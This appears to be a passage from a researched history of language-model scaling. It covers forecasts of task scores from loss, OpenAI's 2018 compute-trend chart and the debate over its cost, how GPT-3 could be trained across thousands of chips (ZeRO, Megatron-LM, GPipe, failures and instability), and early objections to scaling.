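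The reply weakens the claim that such abilities cannot be foreseen, since a finer measure may reveal progress in small models. But a sum with only two correct digits is of little use to someone who needs the right answer, so usefulness can still increase abruptly. Better measures also do not remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviews the dispute and cites later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent".

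### Forecasting task scores from loss

Researchers have since tried to find formulas that predict task performance from loss, and have had more success with averages than with single tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) showed that loss can predict the average error over many tasks, but left predictions for individual tasks to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined each of the 46 tasks in that study. On 18 of them, the score followed a simple function of the loss. On the other 28, the score was too noisy to use, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse as the loss fell, or jumped suddenly.

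They also found that the result can depend on the text used to measure the loss. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. At a given loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama did better. When they measured the loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 did better.

The relation between loss and abilities is more regular among models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This supports the scaling bet in one respect, because it means that a large model will not lack abilities that a smaller one would have at the same loss. But it does not show which abilities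 come with a loss that no model has reached, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that these are often hard to predict.

Task scores also depend on things other than the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training a model to follow instructions after pretraining can substantially change its scores, even with the same pretraining compute. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) leaves out the loss and predicts scores from training compute and the amount of context in the prompt. Scores are also imperfect evidence of ability. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem, which should make no difference, sharply shifted models' results.

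Hu and colleagues made better forecasts by replacing the simple formula with a small neural network, which they trained on records of 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the model's loss on each of 256,000 tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. The standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to score, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the team gave it the true future loss.

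The team then removed parts of the input to find out what had helped. About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible model and the earlier scores on the same task, and about 10% from the losses on individual tokens. Adding only the average loss brought no improvement over the earlier scores alone. As the weighted sum would suggest, averaging had discarded useful information, because two models with the same total loss can differ in which tokens they predict well.

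The network also gave good forecasts for models of up to 12 billion parameters, well beyond the sizes it had trained on. But the tests covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers, not open-ended writing. The method also needs results from the first fifth of a run to forecast the rest, so it can help a laboratory only after it has started a large run, when deciding whether to finish it.

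## Forecasts of training compute made in 2018 and 2019

Public discussion of the cost of training larger models mostly started from a chart that OpenAI published in *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018. The chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows the compute used in the largest training runs growing far faster than computers were improving.

### Fifteen systems and a 3.4-month doubling time

The chart covers 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were published with enough detail to estimate that compute. Eight of the systems dealt with images, four played games, two translated text and one transcribed speech.

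For most of them, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Where a paper lacked the necessary detail, OpenAI worked from the hardware instead. It multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed that the chips probably reached, usually a third. Both methods work for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. It trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards:

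2 cards × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

Counting operations gives about 0.005. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which is enough for a quantity that grew 300,000-fold.

The table lists some of the estimates. All are OpenAI's except the one for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which comes from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018).

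| System | Year | Task | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Recognizing images | 0.005–0.006 |
| Seq2Seq | 2014 | Translation | 0.09 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | Transcribing speech | 0.25–0.30 |
| Xception | 2016 | Recognizing images | 5 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | Designing image-recognition networks | 22–31 |
| Google's neural translation system | 2016 | Translation | 79 |
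| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Playing Go | 1,860 |

On the line of best fit, training compute doubles every 3.4 months, which is slightly more than a tenfold increase each year. Under Moore's law, which OpenAI took as a doubling every two years, compute would have grown only sevenfold over the period. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records that the post originally gave doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law. Several early responses use the original figures.

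Faster chips explain only part of the growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Most large runs before 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and those in the next two years used 10 to 100. After that, specialized chips such as Google's TPUs, and training methods that are easier to split across many machines, raised the limit again. This explanation was a reason for caution about extrapolating the trend, because a field can move from two gaming cards to millions of dollars' worth of hardware only once. After that, ten times the compute costs nearly ten times as much, unless chips become much cheaper.

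In November 2019 OpenAI extended the data back to 1959, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. From 1959 to 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. At that rate, a 300,000-fold increase would take about 36 years, whereas after 2012 it took a little over five. The "AI winters", when enthusiasm and funding collapsed, seem to have had little effect on the trend. OpenAI considered the older estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten. It suggested that growth was slower before 2012 because of both the compute available and researchers' willingness to spend on larger experiments.

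### What people concluded from the trend

OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Many start-ups were designing chips for AI. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network compute to run finished models, so they could justify buying far more chips than training alone required. OpenAI concluded that work on safety and malicious use should begin at once. It later added that governments should consider more funding for academic research.

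Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a bolder conclusion in his June 2018 testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He cited the trend as a reason why artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might arrive sooner than commonly expected. He expected the trend to continue and wrote that existing technology allowed substantial increases in compute every year for at least five years. He left open whether that would be enough without a breakthrough in algorithms or hardware.

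Ben Garfinkel argued in "Reinterpreting 'AI and Compute'" (December 2018) that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If compute had grown faster than people thought, then each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would reach its limits sooner. He noted that in other sciences, such as drug development, people usually treat rapidly growing inputs as a reason for pessimism.

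Suppose someone had attributed the progress since 2012 to a sevenfold increase in compute, which is 0.85 factors of ten. The actual increase was 300,000-fold, or 5.5 factors of ten, so a tenfold increase had brought less than a sixth of the progress that this person assumed.

Garfinkel's argument is sound as a reading of the chart, which measures only compute. OpenAI wrote that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably, but it plotted no performance data. Kaplan and colleagues later measured a compute law for language models, and found that the return on added compute was small, as Garfinkel would have expected, but steady.

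*On AI and Compute*, a reply to Garfinkel, largely accepted his reasoning but considered what would happen if AI systems passed the brain's computing power before the trend stopped. Carey had calculated the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within three and a half years. But the estimates ranged from 200 to 7 × 10¹³ petaflop/s-days, too wide a range to support a forecast. Garfinkel also doubted that anyone could show this much compute would be nearly enough to match human abilities.

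### How long anyone could pay

Carey's main question was how soon the trend would become unaffordable. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of a given amount of compute had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on the period measured. The cost of the largest experiment therefore grows each year by

1/0.97 − 1/P factors of ten

where P is the number of years in which the price falls tenfold. This gives a tenfold rise in cost every 1.1 to 1.3 years. Carey's own upper figure is 1.4, because of a small slip in the conversion that barely affects the result.

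Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. Private spending would reach this limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, the share spent on the Manhattan Project, could sustain the trend for five or six years. If new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another three or four. He described these as upper limits, since the growth could stop earlier for other reasons.

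Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice president for AI, thought the limit was much closer. In July 2019 he said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019). He repeated the warning to *Wired* that December, according to Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*. He said that costs were rising tenfold a year and that a leading experiment might already cost seven figures, but would never cost nine or ten because nobody could afford that. Pesenti was right that costs could not keep rising tenfold a year, but even on his figures, a laboratory spending seven figures on an experiment could increase its spending at least tenfold before reaching the amount he considered impossible.

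Two papers from 2019 raised other objections to the cost. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum) estimated the energy use, carbon emissions and cloud-computing cost of several language systems. Its most widely quoted estimate was that an automated search for a better transformer design emitted 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. Researchers at Google later calculated that this was about 88 times too high, mainly because the search had used a much smaller model than Strubell and colleagues assumed.

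Their financial estimates are more relevant to the scaling bet. They calculated that training GPT-2 would cost between $13,000 and $43,000 at cloud prices, so a single run could grow more than 200-fold before it cost $10 million. But they also showed that the final run can be a small part of a project's cost. In one of their own projects, they trained 4,789 models at a cloud cost of $103,000 to $350,000, although training one of them cost less than $200. They were concerned that academic researchers could not afford this kind of work, and they called for shared public computing facilities.

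In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues used OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure to argue that the field rewarded accuracy and ignored efficiency. They wanted papers to report the number of operations behind a result so that researchers could compete on efficiency too. They also noted that steady gains in accuracy took exponentially growing amounts of compute. The scaling laws published six months later have the same property. Schwartz and colleagues still saw value in running large experiments to find out what more compute could do.

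### Game-playing systems and language models

AlphaGo Zero topped the chart, which raised doubts about whether the record was relevant to language. The transformer that Google researchers introduced in June 2017 took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, according to OpenAI's appendix, about 1/21,000 of what AlphaGo Zero took a few months later.

A game-playing system can also use compute in ways that a language model cannot. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing millions of games against itself, and separate machines can play separate games with little communication. A language model needs text that people have written, and a model too large for one chip requires constant communication between chips. OpenAI's own measurements of the critical batch size support this, since the largest useful batches by far were for the video game Dota 2.

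The trend is less certain without the game-playing systems, but it is still there. From AlexNet to Google's translation system, compute grew about 14,000-fold in four years, doubling every three and a half months. But OpenAI had multiplied its estimate for the translation system by about 32 to allow for the production version's larger dataset. From AlexNet to Xception, which needed no such adjustment, the doubling time is about five months.

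The growth rate for language models alone depends even more on the starting point. Compute doubled every 2.3 months from the first transformer to GPT-3, faster than OpenAI's trend, but only about every eight months from Google's translation system to GPT-3. Language models started far behind the largest training runs, and the first transformer was a small experiment.

AlphaGo Zero supported the case for scaling up language models mainly as a precedent. It showed that a company could obtain nearly 2,000 petaflop/s-days of compute for one project and would pay for it. It did not settle the engineering question of whether a language model could use that many chips efficiently.

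### The forecast compared with GPT-3

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, that is 9.1 doublings, or growth of about 560-fold:

1,860 × 2^(31/3.4) ≈ 1,030,000 petaflop/s-days

GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about 1/280 of the forecast. The original doubling time of 3.5 months gives 860,000 petaflop/s-days, which is only slightly closer. An error of a factor of two or three in the estimate for AlphaGo Zero would not explain the gap either. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and the trend should have reached that level in early 2018. Even a doubling every two years would have given about 4,600 petaflop/s-days, slightly more than GPT-3 used.

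The 2018 trend failed badly as a forecast, well before spending reached Carey's limits. But the scaling bet did not require compute to grow tenfold every year. OpenAI only needed to afford one run about nine times as large as T5's, and AlphaGo Zero had already used half that much compute.

Carey roughly estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost about $3 million at Google's internal cost, or $35 million at public cloud prices. Twice the compute would have cost about $6 million or $70 million at 2017 prices. A single run that kept to the trend until May 2020 would have cost at least $1.7 billion, more than the $1 billion that Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2019.

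The failed forecast still limited how far ahead anyone could bet on scaling. Carey's objection applied to anyone who expected a GPT-3-sized step every few months for several years, because they were relying on the trend. A laboratory deciding only on its next model could ignore the trend and find out what that model would cost.

### Later estimates

OpenAI's estimate was fairly accurate for the period it covered. A larger set of systems gives a doubling time of 3.7 months between September 2012 and December 2017. Growth has been slower over longer periods. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* cites a 2022 analysis in which compute doubled about every 6 months in the deep-learning era, compared with about every 20 months before it. Epoch AI's *Compute trend post 2010* gives growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010 (a doubling time of 5.6 months), mostly from increased spending, and *Trends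 in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1 times a year (5.9 months).

Compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it doubles about every five months. The yearly growth factor is half that in OpenAI's forecast, but growth has remained faster than Moore's law, though some had expected it to slow to that pace. In a 2022 report also called *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University wrote that the rate OpenAI had found could not last, because of the cost of training, the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors.

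The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, or about 1,600 times the training compute of GPT-3. The 2018 trend would have reached that level in early 2021.

Spending has also passed the level that Pesenti thought impossible. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing 2.4-fold a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The Anthropic totals cover much more than individual training runs.

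Training budgets have grown, but not every leading model now needs a record amount of compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That threshold is about 1.2 million petaflop/s-days, close to what the 2018 trend had predicted for May 2020. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the statement does not rule out larger runs, but outside figures for Anthropic's biggest models are guesses.

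Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to run length, which has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on current trends the leading models' training runs will reach that length around 2027. To keep compute growing at the same rate after that, laboratories would have to add chips faster. The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

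## Whether a hundred-billion-parameter model could be trained

A laboratory that could pay for GPT-3's compute still had to train one model across hundreds or thousands of chips. By October 2019 researchers had published the main methods for doing this.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Training GPT-3 takes about eight times as much memory as the 350 gigabytes needed to store it. Laboratories trained large models in mixed precision, which means that chips do most of the arithmetic with fast 16-bit numbers and keep more exact 32-bit copies where rounding would do harm. They also used Adam, a form of gradient descent that stores two running averages for each parameter. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft project, added up the memory needed per parameter:

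- 2 bytes for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the parameter
- 4 bytes for the running average of the gradient
- 4 bytes for the running average of the squared gradient.

At 16 bytes each, 175 billion parameters need 2.8 terabytes of memory, which alone would fill 88 of NVIDIA's 32-gigabyte V100 chips. OpenAI may have needed less, because Brown and colleagues credit one team member with memory savings for "fully half-precision training", but do not say how much memory this saved.

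Training also requires storing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses. GPT-2's parameters take up 3 gigabytes, but its activations take up about 60 gigabytes when it trains on 32 passages of 1,024 tokens at once. The same calculation gives 58 gigabytes of activations for GPT-3 on a single passage of 2,048 tokens.

A chip can avoid storing most of the activations by keeping only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This cuts the memory for activations from 60 gigabytes to about 8 for GPT-2, and from 58 to about 5 for GPT-3. Recomputing them adds a second forward pass, which raises the computation from six operations per parameter per token to eight, or by 33%.

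Some memory is also lost to fragmentation. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large models run out of memory with over 30% of it still free, because the free space was in pieces too small to use.

### Splitting layers and building pipelines

Data parallelism, the usual way to train on many chips, does not solve the memory problem, because each chip holds a complete copy of the model. Each chip processes its own share of the batch. An operation called an all-reduce then adds up the gradients and gives every chip the total, which it uses to update its copy. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that data parallelism on V100s ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 has. The critical batch size also limits how many chips can usefully share a batch.

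*Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, November 2018) presented Google software that could split individual layers across chips. Each chip holds some of a layer's hidden units and the parameters leading into and out of them. It computes its contribution to the layer's output, and an all-reduce adds the contributions together.

The ratio of communication to computation is proportional to n/b when n chips share a batch of b examples, and to n/d when they share a layer with d hidden units, so dividing either one too finely is inefficient. The two methods can be combined by arranging the chips in a grid, with r rows dividing the batch and c columns dividing the layers. The ratio then becomes r/b + c/d, so doubling both the batch and the number of hidden units allows four times as many chips at the same efficiency. Shazeer and colleagues trained a language model with 4.9 billion parameters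 in 13 hours on 512 cores of Google's TPU v2 chips, and their largest models ran at over half of the hardware's top speed.

NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM* applied the same idea to transformers with only a few changes to ordinary code. Part of each transformer layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. NVIDIA cut A into columns and B into rows, so that with two chips

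output = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each chip can compute one of the two terms without exchanging any data, and a single all-reduce adds them. Cutting A into rows instead would have required an extra exchange to add the chips' results before applying f. Attention is just as easy to split because its heads are already parallel. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

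NVIDIA split its 8.3-billion-parameter model across eight V100 chips and ran 64 copies, using 512 chips in total. Together the chips sustained 15.1 petaflop/s, 76% of what they would have achieved if each had run as fast as a single chip training a smaller model on its own.

The frequent all-reduces require very fast connections. Inside a DGX-2, an NVIDIA server with 16 V100s, each link carried 300 gigabytes per second, but links between servers carried only 12.5. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used NVIDIA's method to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each chip ran at about 5 teraflop/s (5 × 10¹² operations per second), less than 5% of its top speed.

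A pipeline needs much less communication. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, another Google project, divided a model by depth, with the first group of layers on one chip, the next group on a second, and so on. Chips exchange data only where one group ends and the next begins. But if a whole batch passes through at once, only one chip works at a time, because each has to wait for the one before it. GPipe therefore cuts the batch into micro-batches, so that the first chip can start on the second micro-batch while the second chip processes the first. With K chips and M micro-batches, the share of time a chip spends idle is

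(K − 1) / (M + K − 1)

With eight chips, each chip is idle 88% of the time if the batch is undivided and 18% of the time if it is split into 32 micro-batches. In Huang and colleagues' tests, going from two chips to eight made training a transformer 1.3 times as fast with an undivided batch and 3.5 times as fast with 32 micro-batches. With slow connections between the chips, the speedup with 32 micro-batches was still 3.3 times.

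GPipe required each layer to fit on one chip. A GPT-3 layer has 1.8 billion parameters, which take up 29 gigabytes in training and leave almost no room for activations on a V100. A model of this size therefore needed a combination of methods. For example, a laboratory could have split each layer across the 16 chips of one server and the 96 layers across 12 servers. Each copy of the model would then occupy 192 chips with 6.1 terabytes of memory, about twice what the parameters, gradients and Adam's data require. If six copies (1,152 chips) shared GPT-3's batch of 3.2 million tokens, each pipeline would be idle about 4% of the time.

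Brown and colleagues at OpenAI combined the two methods for GPT-3, splitting the model both within its matrix multiplications and across its layers. They chose its exact shape partly to balance the work among chips.

### Dividing the optimizer's data

Rajbhandari and colleagues took another approach, called ZeRO. In data parallelism, every chip stores the same 16 bytes per parameter, although it does not need all of them all the time. ZeRO has each of n chips update 1/n of the parameters. In the first stage, a chip stores Adam's averages and the 32-bit copies only for its share. In the second, it also stores only its share of the gradients. In the third, it also stores only its share of the 16-bit parameters, and receives the rest from other chips just before it needs them.

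| What the chips divide | Bytes per parameter on each chip | Memory per chip for GPT-3 on 1,024 chips | Numbers sent per parameter in each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2,800 GB | 2 |
| Adam's data and 32-bit copies | 4 + 12/n | 702 GB | 2 |
| Gradients as well | 2 + 14/n | 352 GB | 2 |
| 16-bit parameters as well | 16/n | 2.7 GB | 3 |

The first two stages need no extra communication, and the third needs 50% more. Only the third would fit GPT-3 on V100s without splitting its layers. The second would also be enough if the laboratory split each layer across 16 chips, which would reduce the memory needed per chip to about 24 gigabytes.

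### What had run by May 2020

The largest models researchers had fully trained were far smaller than the largest they had run in short tests. Huang and colleagues fitted an 83.9-billion-parameter transformer into the memory of 128 TPU cores, but the largest model they trained had 6 billion parameters. Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, the largest dense language model published before GPT-3, used the first two stages of ZeRO and ran at 41.4 teraflop/s per chip.

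In May 2020, the month GPT-3 appeared, a revised version of *ZeRO* reported speed tests on models with up to 170 billion parameters. With layers split across up to 16 chips, 400 V100s ran a 100-billion-parameter model at over 38 teraflop/s each, about 30% of their top speed. Larger models ran slightly slower because they left less memory for large batches. The tests showed that a model of nearly GPT-3's size could run efficiently on existing chips, but not whether it would learn properly over a full training run.

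The paper's figures for a trillion parameters were calculations, and the team had not yet implemented the third stage. With all three stages, such a model would need about 16 gigabytes of memory on each of 1,024 chips. The team estimated the training time from BERT-large, which took 67 minutes to train on 1,024 chips. A trillion-parameter model needs about 3,000 times the computation per example, which gives 140 days for the same number of examples. Since a larger model would probably need more text, they expected training to take over a year.

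### The time GPT-3 would take

Dividing GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations by the number of chips and the speed of each gives the training time. A V100's top speed is 125 teraflop/s, but no large model came close to that:

| Speed per V100 (teraflop/s) | Basis | Days on 1,000 chips | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Top speed | 29 | 2.9 |
| 38 | Microsoft's test with 100 billion parameters | 96 | 9.6 |
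| 29.5 | NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model | 123 | 12.3 |
| 24.6 | GPT-3, measured by OpenAI | 148 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 40 billion parameters, layers split across two servers | 727 | 73 |

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) obtained the measured speed for GPT-3 from OpenAI and reported it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. It is about 20% of top speed. An outsider who assumed top speed would have greatly underestimated the training time. *Carbontracker* (2020), for instance, assumed slightly more than 125 teraflop/s and calculated that 310 chips could train GPT-3 in 90 days. At the measured speed, the same chips would have needed about 16 months.

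Even measured speeds can give training times that are too short, because some include recomputed operations. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* reports 140 teraflop/s for each of 1,024 A100 chips. Dividing GPT-3's operations by that speed gives 25 days, but the paper estimates 34. The extra third matches the extra operations needed to recompute activations. If the NVIDIA and Microsoft speeds in the table also include recomputation, the times based on them should be a third longer.

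Adding chips also does not shorten training proportionally. If GPT-3's batch were split among 52 copies of the model running on 10,000 chips, each copy would process only about 30 passages per step. With so few passages, the chips in the 12-stage pipeline described above would be idle 27% of the time.

In early 2020 a laboratory with about 1,000 V100s could therefore have expected training to take three to five months. Google had already completed a comparable run with a much smaller model, its chatbot Meena. According to Patterson and colleagues, Meena trained for 30 days in December 2019 on 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips and took 1.12 × 10²³ operations, over a third of GPT-3's total.

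### Microsoft's cluster

On 19 May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built with and for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020). The machine, an early result of Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, was a single system with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. Microsoft compared it with the TOP500 list and ranked it among the five most powerful supercomputers in the world.

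Each GPU server had a network connection of 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. This was still much slower than the links inside a DGX-2, so Brown and colleagues divided GPT-3 to limit traffic between servers.

The announcement did not establish how many chips trained GPT-3. Brown and colleagues wrote only that they used V100s on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster" that Microsoft provided. Patterson and colleagues took the figure of 10,000 from an NVIDIA press release and used it to calculate the often-quoted training time of 14.8 days. They pointed out that 20 weeks on 1,000 chips would fit the known facts equally well.

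### Instability during training

Training becomes unstable when the updates grow so large that they undo what the model has learned, and the loss rises sharply. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem with deep transformers in 2018. After a few thousand steps, their models became extremely confident in their predictions, so a noisy example could produce a huge gradient that undid the earlier training. They solved the problem by initializing deeper models with smaller parameters and limiting the size of the numbers that the model converts into probabilities.

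OpenAI took several precautions with GPT-3. It kept GPT-2's placement of layer normalization, capped the size of the gradient and raised the learning rate gradually at the start. It also began with small batches and used a peak learning rate one-tenth that of the smallest model in the family. Brown and colleagues mention no instability in their description of the training, but a paper that presents a successful model may leave out such problems.

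The best public record of a similar run comes from Meta, which trained a copy of GPT-3's design and released its logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the loss diverged repeatedly while the team trained the 175-billion-parameter model. Each time, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and continued with a lower learning rate. They also tightened the cap on the gradient early in training. They tried switching to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled.

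OpenAI may not have had the same trouble. Meta's peak learning rate was twice as high as OpenAI's, and its batches were smaller, both of which tend to make training less stable. But PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022, was also unstable. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times even though Google capped the gradient. Each time, Google restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped some batches of data.

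Small models could reveal some of these problems in advance. Zhang and colleagues left out several parts of a text collection because they tended to cause spikes in the gradient of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The full-size model still diverged, so a stable small run did not guarantee that a large one would be stable.

### Hardware failures

All the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so a single failure stops the whole run. Shazeer and colleagues had avoided this issue by assuming "identical, reliable processors". During Meta's run on 992 A100s, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. Over two months, the team took more than 100 servers out of use.

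That is about one restart every 14 hours. If GPT-3's V100s failed at the same rate, its run would have been interrupted about 260 times. The total would have been similar on 1,000 or 10,000 chips, since it depends on the number of chips multiplied by the number of days. But with 10,000 chips, a failure would have occurred about every hour and a half, leaving little time to make progress between restarts. These estimates are rough, because the two clusters used different chips and OpenAI did not publish its failures.

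At the speed Zhang and colleagues report, a training run of GPT-3's size on 992 A100s should take about 25 days, or 33 with recomputation. Their run took about two months, so interruptions and other problems may have roughly doubled the time. A laboratory planning from a short speed test would not have allowed for this delay.

Failures still delayed training more than they threatened the result, because a team could replace the faulty server and resume from the last checkpoint. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips. With four spare servers ready and 360 checkpoints saved during the run, each failure lost little work.

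### The supply of good text

OpenAI could check before training whether it had enough text. Common Crawl alone held nearly a trillion words, though much of it was of poor quality. Brown and colleagues' better sources (an expanded WebText, two collections of books, and Wikipedia) came to only about 89 billion tokens, while the planned run needed 300 billion.

They therefore filtered 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the better sources from raw web pages, then kept mostly pages that scored highly. They also kept some low-scoring pages at random, so that the collection would not consist only of text resembling the better sources, and removed near-duplicates. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. They judged the filter by measuring the loss on other kinds of text, a test that takes little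 compute with small models.

### Mistakes that a checkpoint could not repair

Checkpoints protect a run from crashes and sudden instability, but not from a mistake that was there from the start. If a team finds a flaw in the training text after the run, it has to train the model again or accept the flaw.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove passages from GPT-3's training text that also appeared in the benchmarks they planned to use. Their program searched for shared sequences of 13 words and cut out the surrounding text, but a bug made it fail on long documents such as books. By the time they discovered this, retraining would have cost too much. They measured the remaining overlap and dropped several benchmarks that were almost entirely in the training text, including four based on Wikipedia and one based on children's books. Testing the filter on a few long documents would have cost almost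 nothing and could have exposed the bug before training.

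## The case against scaling in 2019 and 2020

In 2019 and 2020 many researchers doubted that a model like GPT-3 would be worth building, even if a laboratory could pay for it and keep the chips running. Critics objected to the cost and energy use, and also argued that larger models would need too much text, that their test scores came from shortcuts, or that predicting text could not lead to understanding or intelligence. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who championed scaling, recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper met with "much scoffing" at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains.

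Most of the objections combine a claim about principle, such as what counts as understanding, with a forecast of what larger models could do. Results from a larger model can disprove the forecast without affecting the claim about principle.

### How much text a model needs to learn grammar

Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, tested whether larger networks and more text would eliminate grammatical errors. They trained 125 LSTMs, with five layer widths from 100 to 1,600 units, five amounts of Wikipedia text from 2 million to 80 million words, and five samples of text for each combination. Each test item was a pair of sentences that differed in one word. For example, a model passed if it gave "the author laughs" a higher probability than "the author laugh". Harder items put another noun between the subject and the verb,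 as in "the author next to the guards has books".

Wider layers helped up to 400 units and made no difference after that. Accuracy rose when the training text grew from 2 million to 10 million words and from 20 million to 40 million, but not from 10 million to 20 million or from 40 million to 80 million. Models trained on at least 10 million words were over 99% accurate when the verb directly followed its subject. On sentences such as "the movies the security guard has are good", accuracy levelled off at around 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

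The team then estimated how much text would be enough. They assumed that each further doubling would cut the error rate by the same fraction r as the step from 20 million to 40 million words, the largest gain they had measured after the first step:

error after k doublings = current error × (1 − r)^k

This is a power law in the amount of text. The models would need more than 10 billion tokens to reach human accuracy on every construction where they still fell short of people, and trillions to reach 99.99% on most of them. Van Schijndel and colleagues called these amounts unrealistic and suggested that models might need built-in grammatical structure or explicit training in syntax.

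The claim about efficiency was well supported, since the networks learned far less from a given amount of text than people do. The forecast was weaker, because 10 billion tokens was no longer unrealistic. In the same month, NVIDIA presented models trained on 157 billion tokens, counting repeats, and Google's T5 followed in October with about a trillion.

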